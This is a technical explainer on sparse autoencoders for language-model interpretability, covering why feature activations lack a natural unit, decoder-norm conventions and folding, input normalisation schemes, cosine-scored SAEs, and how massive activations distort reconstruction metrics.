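# Normalising and Comparing Feature Activations Across Sparse Autoencoders and Models

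## Why a feature's activation has no natural unit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can understand, called features. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For each piece of text, the SAE identifies the active features and gives each a number, the feature activation, for how strongly it is active.

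Suppose a feature that responds to refusals has an activation of 5 in one model and 8 in a retrained version of it. Refusal may weigh more heavily in the second model, but the two numbers don't establish that, because they depend partly on the text and the model, and partly on a choice of scale that nothing in the model determines.

### The activation vector

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, and this list is the activation vector. (The word "activation" therefore does double duty: the model's activation vector goes into the SAE, and feature activations come out.)

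In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small, one-layer language model. The part they examined had 512 neurons, so each token had a vector of 512 numbers. Such a vector is hard to interpret one neuron at a time. One neuron, for example, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or particular mixture of neurons. An SAE searches for those directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on these vectors. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

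The aim in every case is to write the activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is that feature's activation, which is never negative. On any token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The product $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's contribution to $\mathbf{x}$.

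### One token's path through an SAE

An SAE computes this decomposition in two stages, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

If $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ numbers and the dictionary has $M$ features, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$, then $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with one row of $n$ numbers per feature. Row $i$ is the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, the pattern that detects feature $i$. Multiplying it into $\mathbf{x}$ and adding the feature's entry in the encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ gives the pre-activation $\pi_i$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and what survives is the list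 of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$. Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The decoder adds up the contributions and the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. (Some SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, also subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ before encoding.)

An invented example, far smaller than any real one, has two numbers per vector and three features. The token's vector is $(7, 2)$.

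- Feature 1, which responds to French, has encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and bias $-1$, so its pre-activation is $7 - 1 = 6$.
- Feature 2 has encoder direction $(0, 1)$ and bias $-1.5$, which gives $0.5$.
- Feature 3 has encoder direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias, which gives $-2.6$.

Suppose $\sigma$ sets every value below 1 to zero. Only the French feature remains active, with an activation of 6. If its decoder direction is $(1, 0)$ and the decoder bias is $(0.8, 1.9)$, the reconstruction is $(6.8, 1.9)$, which is close to the original vector.

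Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ penalises activations that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Some SAEs have no penalty and enforce sparsity through $\sigma$ alone. Four versions recur in the literature.

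Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty. Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and $S$ is the sum of the feature activations.

The TopK rule of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty. At each token, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so the average number of active features per token (L0) is $k$ by construction.

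BatchTopK applies the same idea to many tokens at once. The SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token can have more than $k$ active features and another fewer (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise a token's activations would depend on the other tokens in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure for every SAE it trains.

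Each feature in a JumpReLU SAE has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts along with the weights. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues train this SAE with a penalty that depends on how many features are active, not on how large their activations are.

### The rescaling symmetry

The French feature in the example has an activation of 6 and a decoder direction $(1, 0)$, of length 1, so it contributes $6 \times (1, 0) = (6, 0)$ to the reconstruction. If its decoder direction were $(3, 0)$, of length 3, and its activation were 2, its contribution would still be $2 \times (3, 0) = (6, 0)$. Both versions give the same reconstruction, so we can't distinguish them by measuring it.

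In general, for any positive number $c$,

$$f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = (c\,f_i)\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{c}\right)$$

so multiplying the activation by $c$ and dividing the decoder direction by $c$ leaves the contribution as it was. The encoder can produce the new activation without trouble. Replace $\mathbf{e}_i$ by $c\,\mathbf{e}_i$, the bias by $c$ times the bias, and the threshold $\theta_i$ by $c\,\theta_i$. The pre-activation becomes $c\,\pi_i$, and it exceeds $c\,\theta_i$ on exactly the tokens where $\pi_i$ exceeded $\theta_i$. In the example $c = 1/3$: the encoder direction becomes $(1/3, 0)$, the bias $-1/3$ and the threshold $1/3$, and the token's pre-activation is $7/3 - 1/3 = 2$. The feature fires on the same tokens as before, the reconstruction error is the same, and L0 is the same.

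Each feature has its own arbitrary scale factor $c$, so even two features of the same SAE need not share a unit.

TopK complicates this a little because it ranks features against each other. If the French feature's pre-activation is shrunk by a factor of 20, to 0.3, a TopK rule with $k = 1$ picks feature 2, at 0.5, instead. The exact symmetry of a TopK SAE therefore rescales every feature by the same $c$. Rescaling features individually has to happen after the SAE selects its $k$ features. This is easier in a BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold, because the shared threshold can be replaced with a separate one for each feature.

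Some quantities are the same for any choice of $c$. One is the ratio between a feature's activations at two tokens, so we can say that the French feature is twice as active on one word as on another. Another is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. A third is the length of the feature's contribution, $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, where $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is the norm (length) of the decoder direction. An activation of 6 with a norm of 1 and an activation of 2 with a norm of 3 both give a length of 6. This length is in the units of the model's activation vectors, which is an improvement, but those units also differ between models and layers.

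The same distinction applies to interventions on a model. To remove a feature, Bricken and colleagues subtract $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation vector, and $c$ cancels. Clamping a feature to a fixed value, however, has an effect that depends on $c$. One test in the SAE benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) clamps selected features to negative values, with magnitudes from 25 to 200, to try to make a model lose dangerous biological knowledge. A clamp at $-25$ pushes the activation vector three times as far if the decoder direction has length 3 as it does at length 1, so the same setting has the same effect in two SAEs only if their decoder norms agree.

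The usual ways of labelling features don't reveal the unit. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues had a language model explain features from example texts, showing it activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They scored each explanation by correlation, which also ignores scale. Two features can therefore have the same label and score even if their raw activations differ a hundredfold.

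### How training recipes settle the factor

With an L1 penalty, the arbitrary factor $c$ can also defeat the training, because it changes the penalty without changing the reconstruction error. The French feature adds $6\lambda$ to the loss when its decoder has length 1, $2\lambda$ at length 3, and only $0.01\lambda$ at length 600, where its activation is 0.01. All three versions reconstruct the vector equally well and have the same number of active features. Training that lowers the loss will therefore lengthen the decoder directions and shrink the activations indefinitely, which moves the penalty towards zero without making the features any sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for constraining the decoder, and Gao and colleagues likewise note that the L1 loss can otherwise be reduced just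 by making activations arbitrarily small.

Bricken and colleagues addressed this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Their first implementation reset the lengths after every training step, so part of each optimiser update went into changing a length that the reset then restored. Removing that part of the update beforehand gave a small but real improvement. With unit-length decoders, a feature's activation equals the length of its contribution, so the French feature has an activation of 6. The convention has spread beyond language models. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which trains BatchTopK SAEs on a network that generates molecules, rescales its decoder directions to unit length after each step and includes an automated test that the lengths remain 1.

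The other remedy leaves the decoder norm free and changes the penalty. It comes from the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, where the sparsity term is

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The penalty on the French feature is now $6\lambda$ whatever its decoder length, so lengthening the decoder no longer reduces it. The team behind the recipe believed this was the most important change it had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*. It also noted that a feature's activation is now conceptually $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ rather than $f_i$. To keep its analysis code simple, the team converts each trained SAE into one with unit-length decoders and identical predictions. It does this by multiplying each feature's encoder direction and encoder bias by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ and dividing the decoder direction by the same number. Moving a factor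 between weights like this is called folding. In the example, folding is the rescaling with $c = 3$, which changes the version with activation 2 and decoder length 3 back to activation 6 and length 1.

Newer sparsity rules keep this part of the recipe. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) switches to JumpReLU and replaces the plain sum with a penalty that flattens out for large values, but the penalty still acts on $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, and the folding step is the same. Its formulas cover weights and biases, but a JumpReLU SAE's thresholds must be rescaled too. Because the recipe stores thresholds as logarithms, this means adding $\ln\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ to each stored value.

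So both conventions give the same quantity, provided that someone does the folding. Without it, the raw activations of a free-norm SAE are hard to interpret, because the loss doesn't favour any particular decoder length and the final length depends on the starting length and the path training took. The suggested starting length is about 0.1 in the April 2024 recipe, while the January 2025 recipe draws the decoder entries from a range that gives a length of about 0.58, nearly six times as long.

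When a sparsity rule doesn't penalise activation size, rescaling a feature doesn't lower the loss, so the decoder norm is a convention. Gao and colleagues call normalisation optional for TopK, though they kept it because it slightly improved reconstruction. Conventions get mixed, sometimes within one study. Gao and colleagues fixed decoder norms at one for the L1 baselines they trained on GPT-2 small but left them unconstrained for those on GPT-4. In June 2024, Anthropic compared TopK SAEs with Gated SAEs, a variant that detects a feature and estimates its size in separate steps, and left decoder norms unconstrained only for the Gated SAEs. The comparison included average feature activations, which are in the same unit for both types only after folding the decoder norms into the activations.

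Typical activation values can differ between SAEs even when they share a scaling convention. Anthropic's April 2024 results list the sum of feature activations per token and L0, and dividing the first by the second gives the mean activation of an active feature. At the same $\lambda$ and dictionary size, this mean was about 0.30 for an SAE on a one-layer model, and 0.81 and 0.58 for SAEs on two sites in a four-layer model. An activation of 0.6 would be about twice the average in the one-layer model's SAE but below average in the SAE with a mean of 0.81.

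### Three kinds of comparison

What "more active" can mean depends on what the two numbers have in common.

Feature indices don't correspond across separately trained SAEs, even when both are trained on the same model, so comparing activations first requires finding a pair of features that respond to the same concept. One feature in the pair could then be "more active" because it fires on a larger share of tokens, makes a longer contribution to the activation vector, or is higher relative to its own usual level on some fixed body of text. These measures can disagree, since a feature might fire rarely but make long contributions. Comparing raw activation values is meaningless without knowing the decoder norms. Even contribution lengths are directly comparable only when the two SAEs reconstruct vectors on the same scale, which is a reasonable assumption for two SAEs on one layer of one model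 if they process their inputs the same way, but a poor one across models.

When one SAE is applied to two models, typically a model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the features need no matching, and $c$ is the same on both sides, so the arbitrary factor cancels. If the French feature's activation is 6 in the first model and 9.5 in the second, the second model's activation vector reaches further along the feature's encoder direction. This may be only because the second model's vectors are longer overall. In the worked example, suppose they are 50 per cent longer, so that $(7, 2)$ becomes $(10.5, 3)$. The French feature's activation is then $10.5 - 1 = 9.5$, a rise of 58 per cent. Feature 2, previously inactive, has a pre-activation of $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ and crosses the threshold. The model represents nothing new, since every vector still points the same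 way. Multiplying the feature activations by a constant cannot undo the change, because the biases and thresholds stayed fixed while the vectors grew. A higher activation therefore shows that the SAE, which was fitted to one model, responds more to the other, but not that the concept plays a larger part in that other model.

The last arrangement trains one dictionary on several models at once. In a crosscoder, the best-known design of this kind, each feature has a single activation per token, shared by all the models, and a separate decoder direction for each model. Because the activation is shared, "more active in model B" can only mean that the feature's decoder direction for B is longer, so the same activation contributes more there. For example, if the activation is 2 and the decoder lengths are 3 for A and 1.5 for B, the contributions are 6 and 3. An activation of 6 with lengths 1 and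 0.5 gives the same contributions. Rescaling changes both decoder lengths by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't depend on $c$, but it does depend on how the two models' vectors were scaled before training.

### Differences of scale and differences of response

In all these comparisons, two activations can differ in two ways. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that an encoder's output indicates whether a feature is present (positive) or absent (zero), and that the output's size estimates how much of the feature there is. Rescaling affects only the size. The table shows invented activations of a "French" feature on three tokens in four SAEs, all with unit-length decoders.

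| Token | SAE A | SAE B | SAE C | SAE D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French word in a French sentence | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| English name in a French sentence | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish word in a Spanish sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A and B differ only in scale, with each value in A's column three times the corresponding value in B's. This can happen even with unit-length decoders, for instance if the vectors in B's training data were a third as long. Part of the gap can also come from shrinkage, the tendency of size penalties to push activations below their proper values.

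C matches A on the clearest case but is zero on the English name. It might have a higher threshold, or another of its features might cover names in foreign text. Either way, no multiplier can turn C's zero into A's 3. D seems to respond to Romance languages, or perhaps to words that French and Spanish share, but its top value is the same as A's, so someone who looked only at the strongest example would call them the same feature. Its average over the three tokens also equals A's, so matching the averages would not expose the difference.

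Rescaling a feature cannot change which tokens it fires on or their order from weakest to strongest, so comparing these is a quick first check on any proposed pair of features. If either differs, part of the difference between the features is in how they respond to tokens, and rescaling one to match the other only hides it. Such cases are common in real dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might fire on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, because more specific features fire on those words instead. Its activation on the missed words is zero in any unit.

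## Normalising the inputs to the autoencoder

A feature activation grows with both the length of the activation vector and how closely that vector matches the feature. Researchers therefore often rescale the vectors before training an SAE on them. There are several ways to do this, and the choice sets the unit of every feature activation. Some methods also change which features the SAE learns, and rescaling the feature activations afterwards can't undo that.

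### From input norm to feature activation

The product of an encoder direction and an activation vector equals the two norms times the cosine of the angle between them, so the pre-activation is

$$\pi_i = \|\mathbf{e}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{x}) + b_i$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. (If the SAE subtracts its decoder bias first, $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector after that subtraction.) The vector $(7, 2)$ from the French example has a norm of 7.28 and a cosine of 0.96 with the French feature's encoder direction. Their product is 7, and adding the bias of $-1$ gives an activation of 6. A vector with half that cosine and twice the norm would also give 6, so the same activation can come from a close match with a vector of ordinary norm or a looser match with a vector of large norm.

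Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, object that the language model barely uses the norm that the encoder is measuring. In most modern language models, each attention or feed-forward step first passes its input through a function called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}\odot\mathbf{g}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\mathbf{g}$ multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. Dividing by $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ removes the length. An SAE usually reads the vector just before this step, in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. Naihin and Stambler tested how much the length matters by swapping either the directions or the lengths of random pairs of tokens' vectors. Measured by KL divergence, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths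 at the same layer.

### How far norms differ

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that raw activation norms in Google's Gemma 2 models vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Their paper, *Gemma Scope*, describes a public suite of more than 400 SAEs for these models.

Within a layer, a few tokens can have far longer activation vectors than the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) filtered out long vectors in Qwen3-8B-Base with cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens, about one for each 128-token passage, so the vectors for those tokens were more than 20 times as long as the median and no others exceeded 5 times. At layer 30, the outliers were between 10 and 20 times the median. In DINOv2-base,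 a vision model that splits an image into patches and treats each as a token, the longest patch vector was 57 times the median.

Models also differ in width. RMSNorm scales a vector with $n$ entries to length $\sqrt{n}$ before applying the gains. This length is 48 for Gemma 2 2B, where $n$ is 2,304, and about 91 for Llama-3.1-70B, where $n$ is 8,192. Raw feature activations could therefore differ by a factor of nearly two between models of these widths, even if both models represented every concept identically.

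### No normalisation, or one scalar per dataset

Training on the raw vectors ($\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}$) discards nothing and leaves feature activations in the model's own units. The main drawback is practical, because training settings that work at one layer fail at another where the norms differ. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the norm, so the relative weight of a fixed sparsity penalty changes between layers.

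Dividing every vector by the same constant solves this:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{C}$$

Lieberum and colleagues choose $C$ so that the mean squared norm is 1, which makes $C$ the root mean square of the raw norms. Anthropic's convention, as Lieberum and colleagues describe it, gives the vectors a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. Both conventions remove only the overall scale, so the angles between token vectors and the ratios of their lengths stay the same.

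In Gemma 2 2B, a feature's activation would be roughly 48 times as large under Anthropic's convention as under Gemma Scope's. A few very long vectors can widen the gap, because squaring gives them more weight in the root mean square than in the mean. If 99 per cent of tokens have norm 1 and the rest have norm 100, the mean norm is about 2 and the root mean square is about 10. Dividing by the mean leaves the ordinary tokens with a norm of 0.5, while dividing by the root mean square leaves them at 0.1.

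So $C$ depends heavily on which tokens go into the average. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. *Llama Scope* (2024), which provides SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, also excludes the beginning and end markers from training.

The open-source library SAELens controls input normalisation with the setting `normalize_activations`. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library's training guide, sets this to `expected_average_only_in` in its full L1 example and its JumpReLU examples, and recommends that value for matching Anthropic's setup. Its BatchTopK and TopK examples omit the setting, so anyone who copies them gets the library's default. Other numbers in a recipe depend on the input scale. Gemma Scope's thresholds start at 0.001 for vectors with a mean squared norm of 1, which is equivalent to 0.048 at a typical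 norm of 48. The thresholds in Decode Research's JumpReLU examples start at 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the penalty. SAEs trained with the library and shared on Hugging Face come with a configuration file that lists the training settings, so users can check which normalisation was used.

### Folding the scale factor into the weights

The language model still produces raw vectors after training, so the user has to divide each input by $C$ and multiply each reconstruction by $C$, unless the developer has folded $C$ into the autoencoder's weights.

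Lieberum and colleagues do the latter. During training, a Gemma Scope SAE computes

$$\pi_i = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}}{C} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\right) + b_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = C\,\Big(\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the raw vector, and $f_i$ is $\pi_i$ after the JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$.

Multiplying the pre-activations and thresholds by $C$ leaves the same features active, and removes the division by $C$. The released SAE therefore keeps both weight tables and changes only the biases and thresholds:

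$$b_i \to C\,(b_i - \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \theta_i \to C\,\theta_i, \qquad \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \to C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Folding the normalisation into the autoencoder makes its feature activations on raw inputs $C$ times the training values. In the French example, suppose $(7, 2)$ is the normalised version of $(70, 20)$, with $C = 10$. Folding changes the French feature's bias from $-1$ to $-10$ and its threshold from 1 to 10. The feature's activation on the raw vector is then $70 - 10 = 60$, compared with 6 on the normalised vector before folding.

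Gemma Scope normalises its training inputs, but its released activations are in raw units. If the vectors at one layer are typically 100 times as long as at another, the activations will tend to be about 100 times as large too. Dividing each layer's activations by its $C$ restores the training scale. Folding in $C$ differently would have preserved that scale. Dividing the encoder weights by $C$ and multiplying the decoder weights and bias by $C$ also lets the autoencoder accept raw vectors, but leaves the French activation at 6 and gives its decoder direction a length of 10.

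A user who doesn't know whether the developer has folded the factor can make mistakes. For example, dividing the input by 10 before giving it to the folded SAE applies the scaling twice. The French feature's pre-activation becomes $7 - 10 = -3$, no feature is active, and the reconstruction is just the decoder bias, which is the same for every token.

Giving the raw vector $(70, 20)$ to the unfolded SAE omits the scaling. The French feature then has an activation of 69, because the bias of $-1$ is far too small for an input of that size. Feature 2, which should be inactive, has a pre-activation of $20 - 1.5 = 18.5$ and passes the threshold. Dividing both activations by 10 afterwards gives 6.9 and 1.85, which are still wrong.

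With a JumpReLU SAE, or a BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold, these mistakes change L0. If $C$ is above 1, L0 falls towards zero when the scaling is applied twice and usually rises well above the published figure when the scaling is missing. L0 may not reveal the mistakes in a TopK SAE, which keeps $k$ features whatever the scale, so it is better to check the reconstruction error and whether the reconstructions have about the right norm.

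### A mean and a scale for each model

When a study covers several models, a natural extension is to subtract each model's mean vector as well:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}}{s}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean vector over a dataset and $s$ is a single number that measures the typical spread around it. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compare seven robot-control policies. They centre and normalise the policies' internal vectors, then train a separate SAE on each kind of vector in each policy. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean from their crosscoders' inputs and divide by the root mean square norm.

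The scheme keeps the differences between tokens and discards the average vector and the overall size. An ordinary encoder could absorb the subtraction of the mean into its biases, since $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + b_i$ equals $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus a different constant. Centring alone therefore gives the SAE a better starting point for training without changing what it can represent.

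Computing $s$ as a root mean square can distort comparisons between models. If one model has a few extremely long vectors and another has none, scaling gives both datasets the same root mean square norm but leaves their ordinary tokens at very different sizes. With the numbers above, ordinary tokens would have a norm of 0.1 in the first model and about 1 in the second. That alone could cause a tenfold difference in feature activations.

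Some researchers divide each entry of the vector by its own standard deviation. This is a stronger intervention because it rescales some entries more than others, which changes the angles between vectors.

### Normalising each token separately

Per-token normalisation gives every vector the same length. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, need it because they train one SAE on vectors from many layers, choosing for each token the layer that most affects the model's prediction. They compute

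$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\mathbf{x} - m\mathbf{1}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that one vector's entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every vector ends up with a length of almost exactly $\sqrt{n}$. Zeng and colleagues save $m$ and $\sigma$ so that they can restore the reconstruction to its original scale. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues released for GPT-2 use a close relative, with vectors scaled to length 1.

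The scheme preserves the vector's direction (after subtracting the mean of its entries) but removes its length, so the features don't depend on it. The scheme saves the length and restores it in the reconstruction.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the scalar scheme with the simplest per-token scheme, which divides each vector by its own norm. One feature has encoder and decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and a bias of $-0.1$, and the dataset scalar is $C = 10$.

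| | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | (4, 3) | (60, 80) |
| Norm | 5 | 100 |
| Cosine with the feature | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Input under the scalar scheme | (0.4, 0.3) | (6, 8) |
| Activation under the scalar scheme | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Input under the per-token scheme | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activation under the per-token scheme | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Contribution in raw units, scalar | 3 | 59 |
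| Contribution in raw units, per-token | 3.5 | 50 |

The ordinary token matches the feature better, but under the scalar scheme its activation is about a twentieth of the long token's. The bias also removes a quarter of the ordinary token's signal and less than 2 per cent of the long token's. Under the per-token scheme, the ordinary token has the larger activation.

Changing $C$ multiplies all of a feature's activations by the same factor, if the biases and thresholds are rescaled to match. Switching to per-token normalisation can change which of two tokens has the higher activation, so no single factor converts activations between the two schemes. Converting the per-token normalised values back to raw contributions requires the norm of every token.

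### Cosine-scored autoencoders

Naihin and Stambler let the training process decide how much of the norm to use. In their SAE, the pre-activation is

$$\pi_i = e^{b}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^{a}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{x}) + b_i$$

with $\mathbf{x}$ centred on the decoder bias and every encoder direction held at length 1. The exponent $a$ is learned, and so is $b$, which sets the overall scale. At $a = 1$ the score is the usual product. At $a = 0$ only the angle counts. Setting $a$ to zero permanently doesn't work in practice, because the decoder must rebuild vectors at full length from activations that carry no information about length.

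The main experiment trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. An exponent shared by all features started at zero and settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the mean was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. With an exponent of 0.26, making a vector 20 times as long multiplies the score by about 2.2.

All three SAEs explained 77 per cent of the variance. They differed in how accurately the single best feature for a labelled concept classified texts. Averaged over eight datasets and three training runs, this accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE, 0.808 with the shared exponent and 0.813 with individual ones. The SAE with individual exponents did best on seven datasets. On the eighth, sentiment, the standard SAE was 3.5 percentage points better, which may mean the norm carries information about sentiment.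 The gains were largest for identifying human languages and programming code, but the average gain without those tasks was still 9.1 points.

Most of the gap came from features that the standard SAE never learned. The standard SAE's features with no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. The corresponding ratio for the cosine-scored SAE was 4.7. Naihin and Stambler's explanation is that long vectors take so many places in BatchTopK's batch-wide ranking that features responding to content on ordinary tokens are selected too rarely to develop.

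This can't be the whole explanation, because an advantage of 5 to 7 points remained under per-token TopK, where tokens don't compete. A token's norm multiplies all its dot products equally, so within one token it can change the ranking only through the biases. Naihin and Stambler also blame unequal encoder norms. Their design removes this inequality, which may explain some of the improvement.

Naihin and Stambler report one result that is hard to reconcile with their overall FVE of 0.77. On the quarter of tokens with the longest inputs, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs and its FVE was $-184$, while the cosine-scored SAEs had small positive values. If an ordinary average over all the tokens also gave 0.77, that quarter could account for only about 0.1 per cent of the variance. They compute the overall figure per token and then aggregate it, so the weighting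 probably differs from that of an ordinary average. The failure on long tokens looks real, since a separately trained SAE had the same problem, but its exact size is uncertain.

The cosine-scored features were no easier to interpret in general. A language-model judge rated 19 to 21 per cent of features as interpretable in each of the three SAEs. The evidence supports a narrower benefit, which is that more of the labelled concepts have a single feature that tracks them. This advantage doesn't hold at every layer. The exceptions include deep layers in models that use LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm.

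### Massive activations

The second problem with the very long vectors is that they affect the scores researchers use to judge an SAE. These vectors are long because of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. Because the values are so large, most of the variance in a dataset can lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

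The unexplained share of the variance, $U = 1 - \text{FVE}$, is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error everywhere else. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance,

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is about $U_{\text{total}}/(1 - w_1)$. In DINOv2-base, PC1 had 96.2 per cent of the variance. The SAE left 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 per cent of the variance outside PC1, a fraction 26 times as large. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

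One model may therefore have a higher FVE than another only because PC1 accounts for more of its variance. For example, register tokens, which are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results, cut PC1's share to 4 per cent in one version of DINOv2. Total unexplained variance rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.013 to 0.43, while the error outside PC1 rose only from 0.34 to 0.44.

PC1 also distorts the features an SAE learns. TopK does not penalise large activations, so many different sets of features can add up to the same large PC1 component, and each training run produces a different set. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In three of the models they tested, about 63 of the 64 features active on massive-activation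 tokens were at least partly aligned with PC1. Because the activation vectors for these tokens are so long, these features probably also produce many of the largest feature activations in the data, and they are poor candidates for comparison.

The repair that Delisle and Tan propose removes PC1 before encoding and adds it back to the reconstruction. With $\mathbf{v}_1$ as a unit vector along PC1, the SAE trains on

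$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) - \big(\mathbf{v}_1\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\,\mathbf{v}_1$$

In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving out any feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1, which excludes at most about 4 per cent of the features in use.

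Simpler remedies work on some models and fail on others. Excluding the first token of each passage cut PC1's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7 per cent. Per-token normalisation didn't reliably help either. Dividing each centred vector by its norm left the error outside PC1 almost unchanged in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, also subtracting each vector's average entry, much as ScopeSAE does, raised that error from 0.32 to 0.47. Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens and measured reconstruction, so their results are compatible with those for cosine scoring, where the main gain was in concept detection.

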